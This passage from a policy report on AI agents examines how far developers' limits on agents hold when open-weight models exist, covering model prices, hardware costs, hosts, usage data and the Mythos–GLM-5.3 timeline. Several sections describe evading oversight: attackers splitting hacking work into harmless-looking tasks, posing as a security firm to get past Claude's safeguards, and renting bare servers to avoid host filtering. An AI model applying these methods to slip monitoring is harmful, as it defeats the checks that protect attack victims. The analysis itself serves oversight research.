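| After the May cut | 0.44 | 0.0036 | 0.87 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| From 17 August, peak | 1.32 | 0.04 | 3.96 |

The rise mostly undid the May cut. Even during peak hours, new input cost less than in April, but output cost 14% more and cached input nearly three times as much. Agents depend most on cached input because their scaffolds keep resending the record. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* linked the increase to a shortage of computing power. Other companies could still host V4 Pro and set their own prices, though they were buying chips in the same market.

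Over the longer term costs are falling, but estimates of how fast differ. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is also a closed model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

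Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. The results differ largely because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale and adjusts their prices for ability, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall much faster than the market as a whole does.

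Someone trying to escape a developer's limit is that kind of buyer, so the faster rate seems more relevant. At 13-fold a year, an agent run that costs $85 today would cost about $36 after four months and $6.50 after a year. At Zhu's rate, it would still cost $51 after a year. But Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and none involves a long job with tools. After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's record of the cheapest options, too few to rule out the 13-fold rate.

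Prices also fall more slowly the longer an ability has been available. Roodman and Bye found that prices initially fell 75-fold a year, but two years later fell 4.7-fold a year. This pattern fits Mozilla's finding that the cheapest GPT-4-class model became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Waiting a few months therefore saves much more when an ability first appears than it does two years later.

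### The price of a finished task

A coding agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). The problems on which agents used the most tokens also had the lowest success rates, so spending more does not reliably lead to success. An agent that is stuck keeps reading files and running commands, and each step adds to the cost.

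In an extreme case from *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, running the 12 tasks three times each cost about $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $193.93 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's bill was high because it read about 228 million tokens, not because each token was expensive. Even with the charge for output included, the bill comes to 85 cents per million tokens read. Fable 5 costs far more per token, but it finished the same set for $57.82 and scored higher.

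Weak models can waste time as well as tokens. GPT-5-nano had the lowest token price in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026). However, it averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the study, failed runs cost 27% more than successful ones.

#### Retries

If every task is equally hard, and each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a completed task is *c* ÷ *p*. An open-weight agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore costs $4 per completed task, the same as a closed agent that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds three quarters of the time.

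Retries cost more per completed task when tasks vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. If each attempt costs *c*, trying every task once completes half of them, at 2*c* per completion. Retrying the failures means retrying mostly hard tasks, because most of the easy ones have already succeeded. The two rounds together complete 59% of the tasks at an average cost of 1.5*c* per task, which raises the cost per completion to about 2.5*c*. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the cost per completion would stay at 2*c*.

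Huang checked this against recorded runs of GPT-5 on 500 software bugs. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the share completed from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. The fourth attempt cost about $10 for each additional completion. In separate runs of 12 configurations built around open-weight coding models, allowing four attempts raised the cost per completion by about 77%.

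All this assumes that checking whether an attempt worked costs nothing. If each check costs *v*, a completed task costs (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p* in the simple case. Suppose an open-weight agent costs $0.28 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, a closed one costs $12.50 and succeeds 75% of the time, and a person spends $20 worth of time on every check. (The two model costs are realistic, as the next figures show, but the rest is invented.) The open-weight agent then costs $40.56 per completed task and the closed one $43.33, even though the closed model costs about 45 times as much per attempt.

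An attacker often pays nothing to check an agent's work, because a break-in either works or fails. A cheap agent therefore keeps its whole price advantage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. That is far more than an ordinary task costs, but little compared with hiring a specialist.

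#### AISI's and CAISI's comparisons

AISI calculated the cost of its attack on a simulated network using 100 million tokens per run. At July's prices, a run cost about $85 on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in that test, so comparing their costs is fair, but V4 Pro made less progress.

AISI's second comparison covers narrow hacking tasks and includes only those that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro, which are the figures used above. Restricting the tasks this way makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out the retries that a less reliable model would need on harder work.

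DeepSeek raised its prices in August, so the $1.19 figure is out of date. At July's rates, 100 million tokens of new input would have cost about $43, so the total could be $1.19 only if about 98% of the tokens were cached. At the new rates, the same mix of cached and new tokens would cost about $7 to $8 at peak times and half that off-peak. These figures are calculated from the published rates, and AISI has not repriced the run. Opus would still cost about ten times as much to run as V4 Pro, down from seventy times.

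CAISI found a much smaller cost advantage. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, but it used DeepSeek's higher April prices. It also chose a different kind of model for comparison. AISI compared the open-weight models with Anthropic's flagships, while CAISI looked for the American model closest to V4 Pro in both ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified.

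These cost comparisons depend most on which models are compared. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions from data, a run cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents on GLM at October prices. Astra cost more than 150 times as much, but it is one of the most capable models on sale, and the figures are costs per run, whether or not the answer was right.

Small closed models can cost less than open-weight ones. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each model three times per task and divided the total cost by the number of tasks the model solved all three times. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.31, GLM-5 Turbo (which Zhipu offered through its own interface) $0.58, Claude Sonnet 4.6 $2.06 and GPT-5.4 $2.69. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per run as Claude Opus 4.6, but each run cost a ninth as much.

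### Are open-weight models still the best buy?

By the end of October, closed models had regained most of the low-price range. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, from 1% to 300% of the cost of running GPT-5. An open-weight model was the best choice at 3% of the budgets, down from 41% in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had become the best choices at most of the others.

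Village sells a data product built on such comparisons, but it states its method and tested how much the result depends on that method. Extending the range of budgets to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost raised the open-weight share to 16%, because tiny models are the best buy at the lowest budgets. Earlier peaks in the open-weight share didn't last. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best buy at nearly half of all budgets when it came out in September 2025, but closed models had undercut it again by the next quarter. Village suggests that closed developers can train small models on the outputs of their own flagship models and may serve them more cheaply because they have far more customers.

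Mozilla's September figures put the best open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of the list price. This seems to contradict Village, but Mozilla compared the leading open-weight and closed models, while Village examined what else a buyer could get for the same money, which by late October included several cheaper closed models.

How well a developer's limits on its agents hold depends partly on what customers would pay to switch to a model without them. If an open-weight model is the best buy, some customers will switch to save money and escape the limits by accident. If a closed model is cheaper, only customers who mind the limits have a reason to leave, and they may have to pay more. Village's October result would therefore help limits hold, at least among customers who care more about price than about freedom. A developer that restricts only its flagship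 benefits less, because its customers are comparing an unrestricted Kimi at $10 per million output tokens with a restricted Fable at $50.

### The hardware

All these prices are for models that someone else runs. To run a model privately, a user first needs enough memory to hold it:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Quantization rounds the weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits, which reduces the total to 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a small loss of accuracy can matter at many of the steps an agent takes.

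K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. Only about 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are used to process each token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The model therefore does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 104 billion parameters. It still needs memory for all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may need different experts. This design makes tokens cheap for a company that serves thousands of customers from one copy, but it saves much less money for a person who needs the whole copy for one agent.

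CAISI ran V4 Pro partly on Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Companies usually rent them out in servers of eight, with 1,128 gigabytes in total. K3.1 Pro needs two of these servers at 4 bits, which leaves space for the agents' records, and three at 8 bits. Rents vary by supplier and contract, so the table uses an assumed rate of $4 per chip per hour. Anyone with a real quote can scale the last column.

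| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Practical set-up at 4 bits | Assumed rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 16 H200s | $64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | 8 H200s | $32 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 816 GB | 408 GB | 4 H200s | $16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 | 284 billion | 284 GB | 142 GB | 2 H200s | $8 |
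| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | One consumer card | See below |

(The size of V4 Flash comes from TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026), and that of V4 Pro from a forum post, *The Nvidia Tax is Real*.)

The two servers for K3.1 Pro cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month if they run all the time. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, which would cost $1.80 at Moonshot's price for output. Ignoring charges for input, renting the servers becomes cheaper than paying by the token once about 36 such agents are working constantly. A firm with hundreds of agents could easily reach that number. The programmer with the payroll bug never would, and would rent the servers only for privacy or for freedom from someone else's rules.

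In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, more than named any other obstacle. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

#### One consumer graphics card

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for Qwen3.5-27B, which takes 27 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter or 13.5 at 4 bits. A 40-billion-parameter model would also fit at 4 bits, taking 20 gigabytes. The card cost under $2,500 in August 2025, or about 10 cents an hour over three years of constant use. Electricity adds perhaps another 10 cents, so running an agent on the card costs roughly 20 cents an hour.

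Besides the weights, memory must hold intermediate results for every token in the agent's record, which the model stores to avoid recomputing them. If these take up 100 kilobytes per token, an assumed but plausible figure, the 12 gigabytes left after loading a 40-billion-parameter model have room for about 120,000 tokens. A record of a million tokens, which Zhipu designed GLM-5.2 to handle, would need 100 gigabytes. The scaffold can save space by summarising old parts of the record, but this may lose details that the agent needs later.

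Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single RTX 5090 graphics card matched the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier, according to the copy of its August 2025 page on Longterm Wiki. It compared them on two multiple-choice exams, a general index and people's votes on chatbot answers. Epoch warned that developers of small models may tune them more closely to benchmarks, so the real lag could be somewhat longer. Even so, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that billions of people could use a model that runs on a personal computer.

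That estimate is 16 months old, and Epoch's later work on open-weight models does not update it. Mozilla's more recent comparison of the best models for one chip and for one server gives gaps in index points rather than months. A year is a reasonable guess for short jobs. The delay is probably longer for long agent tasks, such as working unattended for a day, because they depend on reliability that small models tend to lack and memory that consumer cards don't have.

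A few set-ups fall between the card and the server. Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktops, which hold a model about 30 times the size of Qwen3.5-27B and would fit in a small company's cupboard. They would serve far fewer agents at once than a rack of H200s, but that hardly matters to someone who wants to run only one.

### Hosting companies as a point of control

Most people will therefore depend on somebody else's machines to run the strongest open-weight models. A host could impose nearly all the limits that a closed developer can, including a cap on how long an agent works, so releasing the weights shifts the power to limit agents from one company to several.

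Hosts' terms usually forbid illegal activity and attacks on other people's networks, as cloud companies' standard terms have long done. These rules cover what customers do with the machine, not how autonomously their agents work. Hosts have little commercial reason to limit autonomy, because they charge by the token and earn more when an agent works all night. A host that caps its agents at an hour would also lose customers to one that serves the same model without a cap.

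Hosts also seem to apply few safeguards in practice. AISI did not use the developers' own services for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests. Whoever ran the models evidently added little filtering, though a government institute may get freer access than an ordinary customer. Some hosts also promise not to store requests, which protects businesses' secrets but prevents the monitoring over weeks and across accounts that would reveal an agent being used for fraud.

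A developer could change this through its licence. K3's licence already required large hosts to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could include identity checks or limits on agents. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter could also apply rules. Stripe, which agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, is a payments company with long experience of checking who its customers are. Governments could also require hosts of the largest models to check who their customers are, much as banks must.

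Rules like these would mainly deter people who won't go to much trouble to get an unrestricted agent. The simplest way around them is to try another host, perhaps in another country. A customer can also rent bare servers and run the downloaded weights on them. The supplier then knows who is paying and how much power the chips draw, but doesn't receive the agent's requests in a form it can read and filter. At the assumed rent, 16 H200s cost about $10,750 for a week. A bored teenager couldn't afford that, but an organised gang easily could, and it could pay with a stolen card or through a front company.

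An attacker who buys hardware no longer depends on a host that could refuse service. Smaller models make this easier, and an attacker may not need the best one available. If a host refuses to run K3.1 Pro for a criminal, the criminal can run a weaker model on an RTX 5090 today and, by Epoch's estimate, a comparable one within about a year of the ability first appearing. Hosts' limits on a given ability therefore last from when the developer's restraint fails until a model with that ability fits on hardware that people can buy without being asked why.

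## Observed use: who runs agents on open-weight models

Hosting companies will sell an open-weight agent to almost anyone with a payment card, so many customers of closed models could leave. The intermediary OpenRouter provides the best record of whether they do. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

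The lead has lasted into the autumn. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion, and the three American models in the top nine for 19 trillion. Not every Chinese model has open weights, but the most popular one, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, does, and it handled 65 trillion.

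### Agents in OpenRouter's traffic

Most of this traffic now comes from agents. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter's records to separate agents from chat, counting tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a tool call. By that measure, agents' share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. Total traffic grew more than 20-fold over that year, so agentic traffic grew about 200-fold.

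The paper does not split the agentic share between open-weight and closed models, but two other figures give a minimum. In June 2026, 36.2% of OpenRouter's tokens were not agentic. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts Chinese developers of open models at just over half of all traffic around then. Even if their models had handled every non-agentic token, more than a quarter of their traffic would still have come from agents. The true share is probably much higher. Dataconomy quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms".

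Rankings by tokens give agents a lot of weight. In a sample of requests from June to October, Borri and colleagues found that agent requests averaged about 48,000 tokens and coding requests 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. One agent running overnight can therefore count for more than an office of people asking questions. This weighting is less of a drawback for a study of limits on agents than for a study of how many people use AI.

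### Half the tokens, a sixth of the money

During a week in April 2026, open-weight models handled nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens but received less than a sixth of the money spent there, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026).

| Measure | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | Week of 13 April 2026 | 48.4% |
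| OpenRouter, requests | Week of 13 April 2026 | 45.2% |
| OpenRouter, spending | Week of 13 April 2026 | 15.3% |
| Vercel, requests | June 2026 | Nearly a third |
| Vercel, tokens | August 2026 | 56% |

Customers were paying about five times as much for a token from a closed model, so they presumably saw some advantage in it. Sacra describes developers replacing expensive frontier models with open ones for easier tasks. Large companies do something similar, according to a report by the bank UBS described by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June. They did this mainly by routing each task to a suitable model and using the most expensive ones only for complex reasoning, critical code and very long documents.

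Routing matters for developers' limits on agents because limits on autonomy affect long, hard jobs most, and companies still give those jobs to closed models. A company may send 80% of its tokens to DeepSeek and still depend on Claude for the one job that has to run for two days. Its token share would then overstate how easily it could stop using Claude.

Stock market data give some indirect support for this. Borri and colleagues measured companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices moved with agentic traffic, and compared it with growth in their job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to closed agents had 4.7% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. Exposure to open-weight agents made no detectable difference. However, the exposure data date from September 2025, before most of the growth in agents, and the results might be different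 now.

### Traffic that OpenRouter does not see

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Yicai Global points out that its figures leave out requests sent straight to a developer, requests through the large cloud companies, consumer apps, and models running on a customer's own machines. OpenRouter's traffic is unlikely to be representative of how people use language models, although *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of it, describes it that way. Someone who wants to compare ten open-weight models has more reason to use an intermediary than someone who wants only Claude. In the first week of 2024, when open-weight models were far behind GPT-4, they already handled 84% of OpenRouter's tokens.

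OpenRouter's rankings also omit a lot of open-weight use. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have modified. OpenRouter's rankings cover 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day, so this part of one host's business is larger than everything in them. These customers have changed the models' weights, while closed interfaces offer only limited ways to modify a model. However, Lambert calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" because they come from noisy platform data and startups' marketing.

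Open-weight models' share also rose at a second intermediary, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and routes requests to many models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they handled nearly a third of Vercel's requests in June and 56% of its tokens in August, the first majority on record there. Requests and tokens are different measures, so part of the apparent increase may come from the change of measure.

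New OpenRouter figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. On 16 November, Hugging Face began sending the language-model requests made through its own service to OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Hugging Face's customers mostly want open-weight models, so the open-weight share on OpenRouter could rise this winter even if nobody changes models.

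### What developers say

Surveys include people who don't appear in the traffic data. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. If a closed developer imposed an unwelcome limit, most of its customers in this group could shift work to an open model they already used.

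In this survey, using a model may mean only trying it out. Among users of open models, 51% had one in production, meaning in a finished product or working system, compared with 63% among users of closed models, a 12-point gap. As shares of everyone surveyed, the figures were much closer, at about 40% for open models and 45% for closed ones.

The gap is widest in large organisations. Among professional developers at small businesses, the production rates were almost equal, at 53% for open models and 54% for closed. At large enterprises they were 57% and 73%. (According to SlashData, these last two figures are production rates among developers who already use each kind of model, though Shrivastava's article called them adoption rates.) Because large enterprises have money and staff, SlashData concludes that a lack of either is not what holds open models back.

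After infrastructure costs, the obstacles developers cited most often were security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), and the difficulty of deploying and scaling the model (23%). Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those who still used them. Both groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates, but those who had given up complained more about operations. So developers seem to abandon open models more because running them is a lot of work than because they are dissatisfied with the models themselves. A hosting provider can take over most of that work for a fee.

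These findings don't show how many developers chose an open model to escape a limit. Cost and privacy were the top reasons for choosing a model, and Mozilla found that 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership. Licensing and ownership both concern who controls the model, but a company that wants to own its model may not want to let an agent run unsupervised for a week.

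### Why people stay

One person who moves an agent from Claude to Kimi and gets the same work done proves that Anthropic's limits on that work can be escaped. Even a thousand people staying with Claude would be much weaker evidence that the limits hold, because they may need its quality, like the products around it, or never have looked at anything else. Lambert (2026), one of the best-known advocates of open models, reports in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that he was still paying for the best closed model in February.

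Habit seems to influence which models applications use more than which models people use. The average OpenRouter account has used more than five models, and 70% of users have bought from at least two providers. Yet Borri and colleagues report that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month of data, and that the typical application sent all its requests to one. A programmer may try every new release but leave the company's finished agent on its original model.

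The same habit will keep people using open-weight models once they have installed them. Lambert notes that organisations often set up an open model once and never replace it. Closed models retain new users at about the same rate as open-weight ones. On OpenRouter, 5.4% of accounts were still using a closed model twelve weeks after first trying it, against 4.8% for open-weight models. If a restraint pushes an application's owner to switch to an open-weight model, the developer may therefore lose that customer, and sight of what the agent does, for longer than the restraint lasts.

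It is also unclear how much of the growth in open-weight agents came from people leaving closed ones. Borri and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the weekly growth rates of agentic traffic on open-weight and closed models. If customers were mainly moving the same work between the two, one kind of traffic would tend to fall in weeks when the other rose. Growth in demand for both could hide some switching, but much of the open-weight traffic is probably work that nobody gave to an agent before, at least not at closed models' prices.

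### Agent products built on open weights

Many people use an open-weight agent without having chosen one. In March 2026, the company behind Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, released the agent model Composer 2. After a user spotted a telltale name in the model's traffic, the company confirmed that it had built the model by further training Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

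In both cases a company still stands between the user and the model. Cursor can cap how long Composer works or block an account, much as Anthropic can with Claude. But Cursor sets those rules for its own reasons, and Moonshot has no say in them beyond the licence. Control over Cursor's customers has therefore moved from the original model's developer to Cursor. Cursor itself is no longer subject to such control, since it owns its agent's weights and doesn't have to worry about a supplier changing the rules.

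Individuals have more freedom to choose a model. David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, made Kimi K2 his daily programming model in February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own computers, works with every major model, open or closed, so a user who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another model.

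### When Anthropic restricted agent builders

OpenClaw's users had to consider that choice in April 2026. Many had been running their agents on Claude subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances in OpenClaw, and it said it would extend the rule to all outside agent programs. Users could stay with Claude by paying separately for their usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that this cost some users up to 50 times as much as before.

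Anthropic said it introduced the rule because such tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. An agent that works all day uses far more computing power than the flat fee was meant to cover. The rule raised the price of running agents but did not restrict their autonomy, since it set no limit on what they could do or for how long. It still shows how builders respond when a closed developer makes agents harder to run.

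Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that its analyst's assistant would now cost $25 to $50 a day, or roughly $750 to $1,500 a month, for coding, reviewing documents and tidying files. The analyst called that unacceptable and began rethinking his setup. Virtual Uncle, a website with advice for OpenClaw users, listed alternative subscriptions from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which develop open-weight models. It also listed OpenAI's Codex subscription, an option that an OpenAI employee publicly endorsed on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

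Nobody has published a count of where these users went. OpenRouter's records show no obvious influx of them. Its agentic traffic grew by 81% in March, 26% in April and 37% in May. But OpenRouter also sells Claude, and use of the cheap subscriptions doesn't pass through it, so these figures can't rule out a large move to open-weight models.

Two earlier cases had other motives. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of coding agents, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. This was a commercial decision about supplying a rival. Windsurf offered its customers a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and let them use Claude with their own API keys. A different company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July, and Claude then became available there again.

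In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve from using Claude, wherever they operated. It gave national security as the main reason, since Chinese law could oblige such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude to train competing models. Zhipu responded with an offer for developers moving from Claude to its GLM models. In November ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, removed Claude from the international version of its coding tool Trae but kept other models, including American ones.

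| Restriction by Anthropic | Main reason | Known alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Competition | Gemini, or Claude with the customer's own key |
| Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | National security | GLM and other Chinese models. For Trae, other American models too |
| Subscriptions in OpenClaw, April 2026 | Capacity and revenue | Pay-as-you-go Claude, Codex, or plans from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Z.ai |

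In all three cases, another closed model was among the first substitutes. A limit that only one company imposes may fail sooner than the open-weight lag suggests, because builders can switch to any competitor that sells the same ability without the limit. The lag determines how long a limit holds only if all the leading closed developers share it. However, none of the three restrictions was made for safety. If Anthropic limited its agents because they had become dangerous, OpenAI and Google might well impose similar limits, and open-weight models would then be the main way around them.

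### Malicious users

Criminals and spies have the strongest reasons to avoid a developer that monitors its customers, yet many still use one. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work. The operators had split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security company.

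The spies chose a monitored American service that did not accept customers in China, although they could have downloaded a DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model without deceiving anyone. Quality is a likely reason, since even Kimi K2 Thinking trailed Claude Opus 4 as an agent. Claude Code was also a finished product, and a group that can open new accounts may not much fear a ban. In 2024, OpenAI acted against Stop News, a Russian influence operation, and in 2025 it found the group using ChatGPT again.

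However, these reports are a poor guide to how many malicious users stay on closed models, because misuse of those models is easier to see. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, and OpenAI can see what they do with ChatGPT, but nobody has a similar view of an open-weight model on a rented server. As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups use agents, half on closed models and half on open-weight ones. If closed developers detect and report one in five of their groups, and investigators identify the model in one in fifty of the others, there will be ten public reports about closed models and one about an open-weight model. A reader would conclude that about 90% of the groups had stayed on closed models, when only half had.

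Evidence of how people use open-weight models tends to come from chance discoveries or from the victims. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group developing a tool to monitor protests on social media for the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on one of Meta's Llama models, and OpenAI learned of it only because the group had used ChatGPT to fix the code. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency team examined malicious software that it linked to Russian military intelligence. The software used a Qwen model to generate the commands it would run on an infected computer. It accessed the model through Hugging Face, so even this group relied on a host that could have cut it off.

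Some attackers use both closed and open-weight models. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with modest skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Files on a server the attacker had left exposed suggested the use of both Claude, which is closed, and DeepSeek, which is open-weight. An attacker with access to both can give the closed model the tasks it won't refuse and the open-weight model the rest, so the closed model's developer sees only the requests that look harmless.

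Banning a user also stops the developer from seeing what that person does next. They may give up, open another account or move to a downloaded model, and the developer cannot tell which until they return. If reports like Anthropic's become rarer as open-weight agents improve, the reason may be that fewer people are misusing AI, or that more of them have moved to models that nobody monitors.

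## One restraint timed from start to finish: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence of how long an ability stays out of general reach than a ban on one customer, who can go elsewhere unseen. The company withheld the model from nearly everyone, named the ability it was worried about, and announced less than six months later that an open-weight model had that ability too.

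The ability was building exploits, which are working attacks that use a vulnerability, a software flaw open to attackers. Mythos Preview was good at finding vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they worried most about its ability to turn them into complete attacks by itself.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). It set up Project Glasswing to give large technology, security and financial companies access. The Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential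 access, which means giving selected defenders an ability before other people get it. The restraint limited who could run a hacking agent, not how long the agent could work.

### From February to November

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which would end on 28 August (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also dates the release to August, so the weights probably came out on the 28th or within three days of it. The intervals below assume the 28th.

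The starting point is less certain, because Anthropic had the model for some time before it told anyone. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that training ended in mid-February at the earliest, and that Claude Fable 5, which ordinary customers could use, was released on about 9 June. By then, OpenAI was already selling a model with similar ability. It released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI found it to be the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

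| Starting point | To the announcement of GLM-5.3, 14 August | To its weights, about 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February: earliest likely end of Mythos Preview's training | 180 days | 194 days (6.4 months) |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Glasswing | 129 days | 143 days (4.7 months) |
| 23 April: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 113 days | 127 days (4.2 months) |
| About 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 66 days | 80 days (2.6 months) |

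Glasswing's members had a head start of 143 days, which is within the four to seven months that AISI gave in July for open-weight models' lag in hacking. The holding time was longer, at up to 194 days, because it includes Anthropic's internal period. If Fable 5 was the first public equivalent, the public waited 114 of those days for such a model, and the other 80 were lag. If GPT-5.5 was the first, the wait was 67 days and the lag was 127, and OpenAI, not Anthropic, chose when the wait ended.

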